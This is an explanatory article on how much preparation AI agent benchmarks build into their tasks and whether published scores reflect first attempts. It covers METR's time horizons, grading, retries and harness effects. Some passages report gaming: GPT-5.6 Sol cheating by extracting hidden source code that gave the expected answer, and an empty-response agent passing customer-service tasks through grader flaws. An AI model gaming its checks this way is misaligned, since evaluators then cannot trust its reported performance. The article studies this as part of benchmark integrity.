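# Do AI benchmarks measure first attempts at tasks nobody has prepared?

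## What is a first attempt at an unprepared task?

An AI agent is an AI model, now almost always a large language model, that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. To repair a program, for instance, it opens the files, changes some code, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. Researchers and AI companies compare agents with benchmarks. An agent benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, each with a grader (a test, script, model or person) that decides whether the agent completed the task. The headline score is usually the share of tasks completed.

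Before an agent can attempt a benchmark task, people have to install the software, word the goal so that it can be read only one way, and write the grader. They often also pay human experts to try the task first. Much of the work people might want to give an agent has had none of this preparation. People disagree about how well benchmark scores predict an agent's first attempt at such work, and the record so far is mixed. Agents have mastered unfamiliar games and proved open mathematical conjectures, but they have fallen short at open-ended research.

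### One task from prompt to grade

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes several tasks that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses to test agents. One of them, munge_data, is an ordinary programming task. The agent has to write a Python script that converts data from one JSON layout to another (JSON is a common text format for structured data). The agent isn't given the conversion rules and must work them out from example files. Human programmers take 56 minutes to complete the task.

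A language model by itself only produces text, so evaluators put it inside a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop to act in. The harness first sends the model the instructions and a list of the tools it may use. The model responds with a command, perhaps one that prints the first example file, and the harness executes it and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits a script or reaches its limit on time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A program can then grade a conversion script by running it on some input and comparing the result with the correct file. Kwa and colleagues turn every result into a success or failure. For tasks scored on a scale, they set the pass mark at a level meant to represent human performance.

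The score measures the model and the harness together. The same model may fail in a worse harness that cuts off the end of a long error message, so METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness for each model before the real test.

### Four kinds of help

Before the agent types its first command in munge_data, people have given it a lot of help. This help comes in four kinds, and a task can include any of them without the others.

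The first is a working environment with tools, where Python runs and the files are in the locations given in the instructions. An employee given the same task might first have to spend a morning finding out who can grant access to the data.

Another form of preparation is a precise specification with a matching grader. METR's cuda_backtesting task requires the agent to rewrite a program that tests stock-trading strategies so that it runs on a graphics chip, keeps all its functions and becomes 30 times faster. This is a day's work for a human expert, but the target is a number, so the agent can time the program after each change and see whether it is getting closer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Developers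 find this method hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, so a task with an automatic grader is likely to resemble the tasks on which they trained the model.

Documentation is the written account of how a system works and why people built it that way. Munge_data lacks some of it, since the conversion rules aren't stated in words anywhere. A small experiment by Kwa and colleagues gives an idea of the effect of such background knowledge. They compared how long outside contractors and the code's maintainers took to fix real faults in METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Some of what the maintainers knew was presumably not written down, so better documentation would close only part of the gap.

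Precedent means earlier solutions or worked examples of the same kind of task, whether in the model's training data, online or in the task files. Public code contains many scripts that rearrange JSON, and a model trained on many of them has an advantage on munge_data that no one put into the task on purpose. Precedent is the hardest kind of help to remove because, while an evaluator can delete a manual from a folder, they can't delete what a trained model has learned from thousands of similar scripts. Outsiders can also rarely check what the training data contained.

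An open mathematical conjecture has an exact specification, and a proof checker can grade attempted proofs, but nobody has a solution to copy. Someone planning a conference has many earlier conferences to copy from but no pass-or-fail test for the result. Calling a task "unprepared" is therefore incomplete without specifying which kind of help is missing.

### First for whom?

"First attempt" is just as ambiguous. It can mean the agent's first run at a task, the first time its developers have encountered this kind of task, or the first time anyone has done it.

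SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark whose tasks come from large open-source projects such as django and matplotlib. An agent that starts one of these tasks with no memory of earlier runs is making its first run. But the agent's developers have known about the benchmark since 2024, and a programmer on the open-source project had fixed the fault before the task existed.

A task can be new to developers even if other people have already done it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a competition in which entrants built agents using three public video-game-like puzzles, and the organisers ranked the agents on three private ones. The entrants had not seen the private puzzles, but human testers had, because the organisers scored each agent by comparing its number of actions with the number people took. A first run can also involve a lot of trial and error. The winning entry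 took 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels.

An agent can do something nobody has done before even if it has already attempted the task or its developers prepared it for that kind of work. For example, when an agent proves an open conjecture, the successful run may be its five-hundredth at that conjecture, and the laboratory may have spent years training it on proofs.

Even the simplest of these meanings is hard to verify. ARC Prize wanted to count only each human player's first run at a game, to measure learning rather than memory, but could not rule out that some players had practised anonymously before logging in. It left those data out of its standard scoring and planned a controlled study with more than 200 people. Verification is harder with agents, because an agent may have practised on a similar task inside a company months earlier.

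For someone about to hand over new work, a useful definition of a first attempt is an attempt at a task that neither the agent nor the people tuning it have practiced. Whether someone else has done the task before also matters, but that is a question of precedent.

### Skill that preparation can buy

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, is the best-known statement of the idea that rehearsal spoils a test of ability. Generalising means handling situations other than those one has learned from, and Chollet distinguishes two kinds. System-centric generalisation is handling situations that are new to the system, while developer-aware generalisation is handling situations that are new to both the system and its developers.

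A chess program, for example, generalises in the system-centric way, because most of its games soon reach a position that has never occurred before and it still plays well. But its programmers knew that it would be playing chess, and they gave it the rules, a method of searching through moves and perhaps millions of past games. If someone changed how the knight moves without telling the programmers, the program might play badly or not at all, while a human player could adapt.

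Chollet argues that skill at a task depends on what the developers built in and how much experience the system had, and that developers with no limit on either can produce as much skill as they like. A system can therefore score highly on one task without being able to learn the next. Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge and experience. ARC Prize, the foundation that builds tests on this idea, holds that once a system has extensive task-specific knowledge that humans lack, its score measures "the developer's cleverness in encoding that knowledge".

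The argument is sound, though people sometimes stretch it. It establishes that skill gained through preparation is not evidence of general ability. Such skill is not evidence against general ability either, since an agent could have both. The skill is also real, and a client has no reason to object that their accountant has already prepared a thousand similar tax returns.

The distinction between tasks developers foresaw and tasks they did not is also hard to apply to large language models. Probably no engineer foresaw munge_data, but the training data very likely contained similar tasks. For these models, it is more useful to ask what the training data and the harness contained than what the developers had in mind.

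### The time horizon

Much of the debate about agents turns on one number, the time horizon. It is the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues introduced it because percentages on different benchmarks are hard to compare. They time skilled people on each task, run the agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

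$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the time a task takes humans (the geometric mean over those who succeeded), *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The fit estimates *h* and *β* separately for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, doubling a task's length lowers the odds of success by the same factor whether it goes from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten.

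OpenAI's model o3, from April 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues also found that the horizon for 80% success was typically four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50%. A fivefold gap corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86 with natural logarithms. With those values, the curve gives o3 a success rate of 80% on 22-minute tasks, 64% on a 56-minute task such as munge_data, and 22% on an eight-hour task such as cuda_backtesting.

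The 110 minutes refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time therefore explains only part of what makes a task hard for an agent.

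The logarithmic curve is an approximation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. An advance from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But estimates of how fast horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

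Time horizons are now long enough that the method struggles to measure them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR updated its suite in November 2026 with much longer tasks, but the human times for these are mostly estimates. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, gave a horizon of about one human working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra.

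### Trusting an agent with new work

METR advises reading its figures, including that working week, as what a newcomer with little background could do in the time, on self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success. A week-long job that a manager wants to delegate may not be self-contained or have clear criteria for success.

Several organisations have found that agents do worse on the organisations' own work than benchmarks suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also found that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

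Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to estimate the difference. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. Missing preparation may not explain the whole gap, because Naam's benchmark figures are estimates from a general capability index, and office work may also differ from METR's tasks in difficulty and in the standard expected.

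For the manager, the cause of a failure matters as much as its size. If the agent fails because it lacks a working environment or a manual, the company can supply one and the next attempt may go well, but this won't help if the agent fails because nobody has solved such a problem before. Failures also take different amounts of time to discover. A faulty conversion script fails its test within seconds and the agent can try again, while a team may work on a research plan for months before finding its flaw.

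## How much preparation do agent benchmarks build into their tasks?

A manager who delegates a job has to supply a working environment, a clear goal, background reading and earlier examples, or leave the agent to find them. Benchmark builders supply most of these things.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues (reports of faults or requests for features) from 12 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, the model receives the code from before the fix and the text of the issue, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The grader then runs "fail-to-pass" tests, which check that the patch solves the problem, and "pass-to-pass" tests, which check that it hasn't broken anything else. Epoch AI considers this realistic because a programmer who maintains the project would see the same code and issue. But a maintainer's real queue also contains duplicates, misunderstandings and faults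 that nobody can reproduce, and someone has to sort through it before fixing anything.

The table compares SWE-bench Verified with five other benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of tasks done at the command line. Nearly all the tasks longer than a minute in METR's time-horizon suite come from HCAST and RE-Bench. HCAST covers software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning research tasks of about eight hours each. MLE-bench reuses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the most accurate predictions. WebArena consists of everyday tasks that the agent carries out on websites.

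| Benchmark | Environment and tools | Specification and grader | Documentation | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | The agent gets the project's code and a machine on which it already runs. | The issue sets the goal, and tests that the agent can't see decide the result. | The project's manuals and code comments come with the code. | A programmer has already fixed every issue, and the fixes are public. |
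| Terminal-Bench | Each task runs in a container, a sealed-off environment that already holds the necessary files. | An instruction describes the required result, and a test script checks it. | Most tasks use common tools with public manuals. | Many tasks are familiar chores, and each task's author has written a solution. |
| HCAST | The agent gets starter code and data, and can do everything from a command line. | Instructions range from a sentence to a few paragraphs, and a program scores the result. | The starter files typically include documentation. | About a third of the tasks have public solutions. |
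| RE-Bench | The agent gets computing power and often a program or model to improve. | The score is a number, such as a program's running time. | The instructions state the rules, such as which functions the agent may not use. | METR designed the tasks, but some rest on textbook problems. |
| MLE-bench | The agent gets data that someone else has collected and labelled. | Each competition has a fixed measure of accuracy, and the grader compares the agent with human entrants. | The competition page explains the data and the measure. | Many human entrants have published their methods. |
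| WebArena | The agent gets working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites, with accounts to use. | The request is usually one sentence, and a program checks the answer or the final state of the site. | The builders added user manuals for some of the sites. | The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, so many differ only in details such as a name. |

At a job, a worker would have to find or build much of this. A data scientist may spend weeks working out what is worth predicting, getting permission to use the records and correcting them. MLE-bench starts after that work is done. An office worker doing a WebArena task for the first time might have to ask which system holds the order and who can open an account. Someone fixing a bug in a software project usually has to reproduce it first and write a test for it afterwards.

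Every benchmark in the table supplies an environment and a grader, so comparing their scores can't show how an agent would do without either. The benchmarks differ more in how much precedent their tasks have. MLE-bench tasks have a lot, because people have discussed the winning methods in public for years. In HCAST, the amount varies from task to task. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, identified 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used and found that 11 of them had public solutions.

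Preparation can also give away the answer by accident. In fix-git, a Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to find missing changes to a website in the project's history and restore them. For *Every Benchmark is Broken*, the blogger jonathanpgabor used Claude to audit the tasks and found that the builders had left updated copies of the files in a folder the agent could read, so an agent could have passed by copying them.

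### Why builders prepare tasks

If an agent fails because nobody gave it a password, the failure isn't evidence of how well it programs. METR makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to agents and to the people it times. Kwa and colleagues also had at least one person complete each task, to confirm that the instructions were sufficient.

A benchmark also has to give consistent results. METR runs each model six times on every task, which comes to about a thousand runs per model. A program can grade them all by the same standard, while people are slow and disagree. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors grade patches by hand, the correlation between the contractors' scores was only 50 to 60%. The correlation was 88 to 91% for maintainers, who knew the code, but few maintainers have time to grade a thousand runs.

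Preparing tasks is expensive as well. David Rein, who led the work on HCAST at METR, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), that timing people on HCAST tasks cost somewhere between tens of thousands and low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that creating the tasks was the most expensive part. Cost is one reason few of METR's tasks can be failed through a single mistake, since more people would fail such tasks and METR would have to pay for more attempts. Rein also said that METR focuses on software partly because it is easier to grade, whereas it is hard to write a program that can tell whether a story is good.

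An automatic grader requires precise instructions, and precise instructions can remove the hard part of a task. In *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, jonathanpgabor asked GPT-5 mini to write a small version of git, the program most programmers use to record changes to their files. The result passed some simple tests, but it let users record and overwrite files outside the project's folder, a serious fault that the instructions hadn't mentioned.

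A benchmark builder has no good way to deal with this. A test for repository escape would penalise the agent for breaking an unstated rule. Stating the rule would make the test fair, but the agent would no longer have to think of the danger itself, which is part of what companies pay experienced programmers to do. jonathanpgabor added the missing tests for rules that the instructions did state and ran a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, a few times. Three-quarters of its attempts still allowed repository escape.

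Taking tasks from real projects doesn't avoid the problem. OpenAI points out in *Separating signal from noise* that programmers on open-source projects often settle the details of a change in long conversations, so the issue, the final code and the tests don't always match. A test written to check one particular fix may reject another that works just as well.

Task builders can sometimes specify the answer they want without saying how to reach it. In *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks*, Wu describes a task in which the agent had to simulate photosynthesis in a leaf. Some scientifically defensible choices failed because the grader accepted only the results of one family of models. Supplying the equations and constants would have reduced the task to coding, so Wu decided to name the family and let the agent find the rest. This approach works only when there is a single correct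 result.

Precise grading has another drawback, because developers can use reinforcement learning on any kind of work that a program can grade. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors acknowledged this in a reply to critics on METR's website, writing that METR would essentially have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do to make gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance at all. Keeping a task secret can keep it out of the training data, but a company can still create thousands of similar tasks and train on those.

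### Sixteen kinds of mess

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much the tidiness of their tasks matters. They listed 16 "messiness factors", properties they expected to be more common in real work than in their tasks and to make tasks harder for agents. Two contractors and a researcher recorded which factors each HCAST and RE-Bench task had, and a task's messiness score was the number of factors it had.

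| Factor | A task has it if ... |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | it comes from a real problem or represents a whole real job, and nobody has simplified it. |
| Limited resource | the agent has to ration something it can't replace, such as a fixed number of guesses. |
| Hard to reset | the agent can't easily return to the starting state. |
| Irreversible mistakes | a fairly weak human in the field would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score in the first half of the work. |
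| Changing environment | conditions change in ways that matter even when the agent does nothing. |
| Unclear causes | the agent can't easily tell what caused an effect, for example in a computer network that sometimes slows down by itself. |
| Scoring not fully automatic | a person has to judge some of the results. |
| Unstated purpose | an answer could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, such as a language model that takes a minute to produce each token, and the scoring takes this into account. |
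| Unclear scoring | the agent has to balance several goals without knowing how much each one counts. |
| Active opponent | another agent or program exploits weak play. |
| No way to check | the agent has no ready means of checking its answer before submitting it. |
| Real-time coordination | the agent has to coordinate with others or manage several processes at once. |
| Self-modification | the agent has to change part of itself or make itself a new tool. |
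| Self-improvement | the agent has to make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks. |
| Information seeking | the agent has to discover facts it couldn't have known, for example by probing an unfamiliar system. |
| Novel situation | an unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty. |

The tasks' mean messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On HCAST tasks, each additional messiness factor lowered the success rate by roughly 8% compared with what the task's length predicted. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not.

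Records of the agents' work suggest why. Without a test to run, agents often couldn't tell whether their solution was correct. They were also slow to look for information. In one task, the instructions mentioned a file explaining how to use a piece of software, but the agents typically guessed the commands and opened the file only after an error.

However, progress was no slower on messier tasks. Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a tidier half. On tasks that take people less than an hour, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points in each half between January 2023 and May 2025.

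Witkin argues that METR should have made its results on the messier half of its tasks the headline. By the paper's own account, messier tasks are closer to real work, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of them. That figure describes models from early 2025 and earlier, when the longest time horizon was under two hours, so it doesn't show what current models can do. But Witkin's objection to the choice of headline doesn't depend on the models' age.

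METR didn't comment on Witkin's article before publication. On its website, in a reply to critics, METR accepts that its benchmark tasks are less messy, better defined and less dependent on background knowledge than real ones. It argues that the important result is the trend, a doubling of the horizon every six to seven months, and places much less weight on any one model's exact horizon.

Witkin is right that the messier half of the tasks was a better guide to what an agent could do at work in 2025. But the 30% figure overstates the effect of mess, because the messier tasks also tended to be longer, and agents do worse on long tasks, even tidy ones. The researchers also chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time, which probably made the link between mess and failure look stronger than it was.

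METR's finding about the trend is good evidence for moderately messy tasks. The data don't support extending it to tasks like writing a research paper, because no task in the suite was that messy. All the tasks, including the messier half, were scored automatically, so the comparison couldn't show how agents perform when a human judges their work. The analysis also hardly accounts for whether someone has already solved a task. The "novel situation" factor comes closest, but a task can have an unusual constraint and still have a solution online.

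Mess that slows people down doesn't always hurt agents. Kwa and colleagues took a task of finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed the report's name from the question. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 improved from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for the "AR report", found nothing because the file used the name "ARA report", and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked through the files more carefully. This is one task and one old model, but it suggests that preparation that helps a person may not help an agent equally.

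### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Researchers can find out how much the grader matters by changing only the grading and keeping the rest of the preparation the same. METR's *Research Update* did this in August 2025 with 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own programmers an average of 1.3 hours each. METR installed the necessary software for each issue and checked that the descriptions were clear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then tried to solve the issues, and METR graded its patches in two ways. It ran the human programmers' tests, which the agent couldn't see, and it reviewed a sample of patches by hand to decide whether the project could merge them (add them to its code) without substantial extra work.

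The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs. METR reviewed 15 patches by hand and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or faulty documentation. One of the four didn't implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four fit to merge, about a third of the time the original programmers had taken for the whole job.

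The 38% is close to what we'd expect from the agent's time horizon of about an hour, so the issues don't seem to have been unusually hard. Most of the difference between 38% and zero came from requirements that the tests didn't check. The sample is small, though, and METR's staff reviewed the patches instead of the projects' maintainers. Both projects have strict standards, so a small company might have accepted some of the patches.

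METR later repeated the comparison with maintainers as judges. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged and accepted only 68% of them, so METR expressed the models' results as a percentage of this human rate. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the success rate was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automatic grader.

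METR also found some evidence that the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, but not when it included only the models that were the best of their time.

Neither study shows that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each agent submitted one patch without feedback, while a human programmer usually revises a patch after review. METR expects that better prompts would fix many of the problems, since developers can tell an agent to add tests and follow their project's style. But a team using an agent for the first time may not know which instructions the agent needs, and will learn some of them from rejected patches.

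Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, has since built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision whether to merge code. For the first version, described in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and defined what "mergeable" meant for their own project. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grader combines hidden tests with the maintainer's list of criteria on matters such as style and the project's conventions.

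Cognition (October 2026) launched the current version in *FrontierCode 2.0*. Anthropic (November 2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in its comparison. The tasks and criteria differ from METR's, so the rise from zero to 49.1% doesn't measure progress. Still, the new score makes it implausible that the failures of 2025 reflected a permanent limit on what agents can do.

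FrontierCode's grading is realistic, but its tasks are still partly prepared. In version 1.1 the agent gets a copy of the project, a container to work in and a single issue to solve. The maintainers' 40 hours of work per task are also preparation, even though the agent doesn't see most of the result. Once maintainers have written down standards that a grader can apply, developers can use similar criteria in training. Progress on FrontierCode may therefore come partly from models learning to satisfy written criteria, which would help less on projects whose maintainers haven't written theirs down.

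### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

Some work is so hard to turn into prepared tasks that benchmarks largely leave it out. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with 1,016 US occupations. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to the jobs and skills listed in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. The model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time on a random selection of 90 tasks.

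Most benchmark tasks belonged to computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields had few tasks, even where people do most of the work on computers. Wang and colleagues estimated that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark tasks involved management. For legal work the figures were 70% and 0.3%, and for architecture and engineering 71% and 0.7%. The benchmarks mostly tested getting information and working with computers, and rarely tested dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

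Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to builders favouring fields where they can easily write instructions and check results. Their data don't test that explanation directly. Builders may also choose programming because they know it well, or because AI companies want to sell coding agents. METR studies software and AI research partly because agents skilled in them could be dangerous.

The number of tasks is also an imperfect guide to what a benchmark covers. GDPval has only 220 tasks but covers 47.8% of the job categories that Wang and colleagues used, more than almost any other benchmark. Software skills can be useful in other fields, because an agent that programs well can automate parts of an accountant's or engineer's work.

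Adding more tasks from law and management would correct their underrepresentation in benchmarks, but the tasks might lose what makes the work hard. A manager often has to decide what the goal should be and may not know for a year whether the decision was right. To turn such a decision into a typical benchmark task, a builder would have to choose the goal in advance and find a result that a grader could check the same day.

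## Does a published score describe a first attempt?

Earlier tries can affect a score even after the builders finish preparing the tasks. Evaluators practise with the model on other tasks and adjust its harness, the agent retries within a run, and reviewers correct some of the grades. A company that gives an agent a new job must do much of this work itself or go without it.

### From one run to the headline

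In METR's munge_data task, a model has to work out conversion rules from example files. Before METR scores a model on it, staff run the model on a development set, a small group of other tasks that don't count towards the result. They watch how the model behaves, choose a harness, and fix "spurious" failures, which have little to do with the model's ability. METR has described this procedure for the suite it used in the first half of 2026.

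Harnesses differ in how much the model deliberates before each action. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals before the harness executes anything. According to METR (2026), early measurements suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Without practice tasks, a company would have had to guess which harness suited its model.

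METR then starts six independent runs of every task in a separate, larger test set. The agent doesn't remember its other runs, so it can't learn from them. But within a run, it can try as often as its token and time limits allow. On munge_data, it can convert an example file, compare the output with the correct version and change the script.

Retrying within a run seems to help a lot. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used a language model to search the records of 1,634 runs from three of them. Agents that checked their answers, for example by writing tests, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. Agents that recovered from an error during a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed as those that didn't. Some of this may be because easy tasks are also easy to check. An agent writing a business plan can't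 run the plan to see whether it works, so it has fewer useful chances to correct its work.

METR's thousand or so runs could in theory take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because METR has to restart runs when equipment breaks or a task needs fixing. Language models and keyword searches then flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several people review those runs and decide on any score changes. METR also corrects grading errors that count against the agent. In one comparison, the grader had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

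Without such reviews, a score may not describe a real attempt. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agent passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, because some requests were impossible by design and the grader counted doing nothing as a correct refusal.

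A published score can also change greatly depending on how reviewers count cheating. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with ReAct. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's standard practice of counting cheating runs as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

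Most of METR's runs are fairly close to first attempts, because the staff tune on other tasks and each run starts afresh. But the procedure can't remove practice the model had in training. The agent also benefits when staff fix a faulty task after an earlier run exposed the fault.

### One try or six

Once an evaluator has several runs of each task, there are different ways to turn them into a score. The measure closest to a first attempt is pass@1, the chance that a single run succeeds, which evaluators estimate by averaging over all the runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. Some evaluators instead report the chance that all *k* runs succeed, which suits work where the agent has to be reliable. If the agent has a probability *p* of completing a task, and the runs are independent, then for that task

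$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{all } k \text{ succeed}) = p^k$$

The benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks. Two agents with the same pass@1 can therefore have very different results on the other measures:

| Agent's chance on each task | Pass@1 | At least one of six runs | All six runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 50% | 98% | 2% |
| 100% on a third of tasks, 0% on a third, 50% on a third | 50% | 66% | 34% |

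The first agent has only a 1 in 64 chance of failing a given task six times in a row, so almost any failure is worth a retry. The second agent benefits from retries only on the middle third of its tasks, where six tries raise its success rate from 50% to 98%. Retries are wasted on the third of tasks it can't do.

GPT-5's results on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours looked like the second agent's. It succeeded roughly 50% of the time on these tasks, so whether an attempt succeeded depended mostly on the task and only partly on luck. A manager who gives such an agent one new job can't tell from the average which third the job belongs to, but running the agent a second time is a cheap way to get a clue.

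Failing six times doesn't prove that an agent can't do a task. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails six times in a row 53% of the time, and would probably succeed at least once in 50 tries. When a laboratory makes hundreds of attempts at one problem and announces the success, the result can be real even though a single attempt would probably have failed.

Pass@k also relies on someone being able to tell which run succeeded. This is easy with a proof checker or a set of tests. But a company that receives six marketing plans has to choose one, and the five extra attempts don't help if it can't recognise the good one.

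METR's time horizon is based on the success rate over all runs, so it corresponds to pass@1. Other headline scores labelled as a single attempt can include several attempts, because a harness may generate several candidate answers and submit the one that looks best. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, found that scores reported by AI companies on SWE-bench Verified were 2 to 4% better than the best open-source results for similar models. It attributes the difference to prompt design, candidate selection and extra computation, not the models.

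### Dividing the credit between model and harness

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimated separately how much the model and its harness contribute to a score. They used item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use for tests such as the SAT, and applied it to public results from four coding benchmarks. In their version, the probability that model *m* in harness *s* completes task *j* is

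$$P = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j)$$

Here *σ* is the same S-shaped function as in the time-horizon formula, *θ* is the ability of the model or the harness, and *β* is the difficulty of the task. The formula adds the two abilities together. Many models appear in several harnesses, and many harnesses with several models, so the method can separate their contributions.

The models differed much more than the harnesses. Model abilities ranged from −5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while all but one of the 72 harnesses fell between −1.1 and 1.5. For a task that an agent completes half the time, replacing the harness SWE-agent with OpenHands CodeAct 2.1 would raise the predicted success rate to 78%, and replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 would raise it to 99%.

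To test whether the abilities of model and harness add together, Ge and colleagues predicted results for pairs that did not appear together in the data used to fit the method. For a randomly chosen success and failure on SWE-bench Verified, the method gave the success the higher probability 93% of the time. Predictions based only on how often other agents solved each task did so 85% of the time.

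The values for individual harnesses are much less certain. Of the 72 harnesses, 46 appeared only once, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the models they ran. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, ranked eighth from the bottom, based on a single benchmark. When METR compared Claude Code with ReAct using Claude Opus 4.5, it found practically no difference in time horizon. OpenAI's Codex harness wasn't significantly better or worse than Triframe with GPT-5 either.

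Leaderboards also mix the effect of the harness with the skill and effort of whoever entered it. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, avoided this by running seven models in the same three harnesses, none of them modified for the benchmark. They also repeated the runs to see how much results varied by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the same harness.

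There were exceptions. The OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses with one model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and 14 points higher than one of them with a DeepSeek model. An additive formula can't describe a harness that raises one model's score and lowers another's, so Ge and colleagues' result is best read as an average over many pairs of model and harness.

Harnesses seem to have mattered more for older models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists scores for GPT-4o between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the harness, but scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 only between 73.2% and 77.6%. Token use still varies with the harness. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) measured score differences of 0 to 8 points between harnesses running the same model, while the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of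 40.

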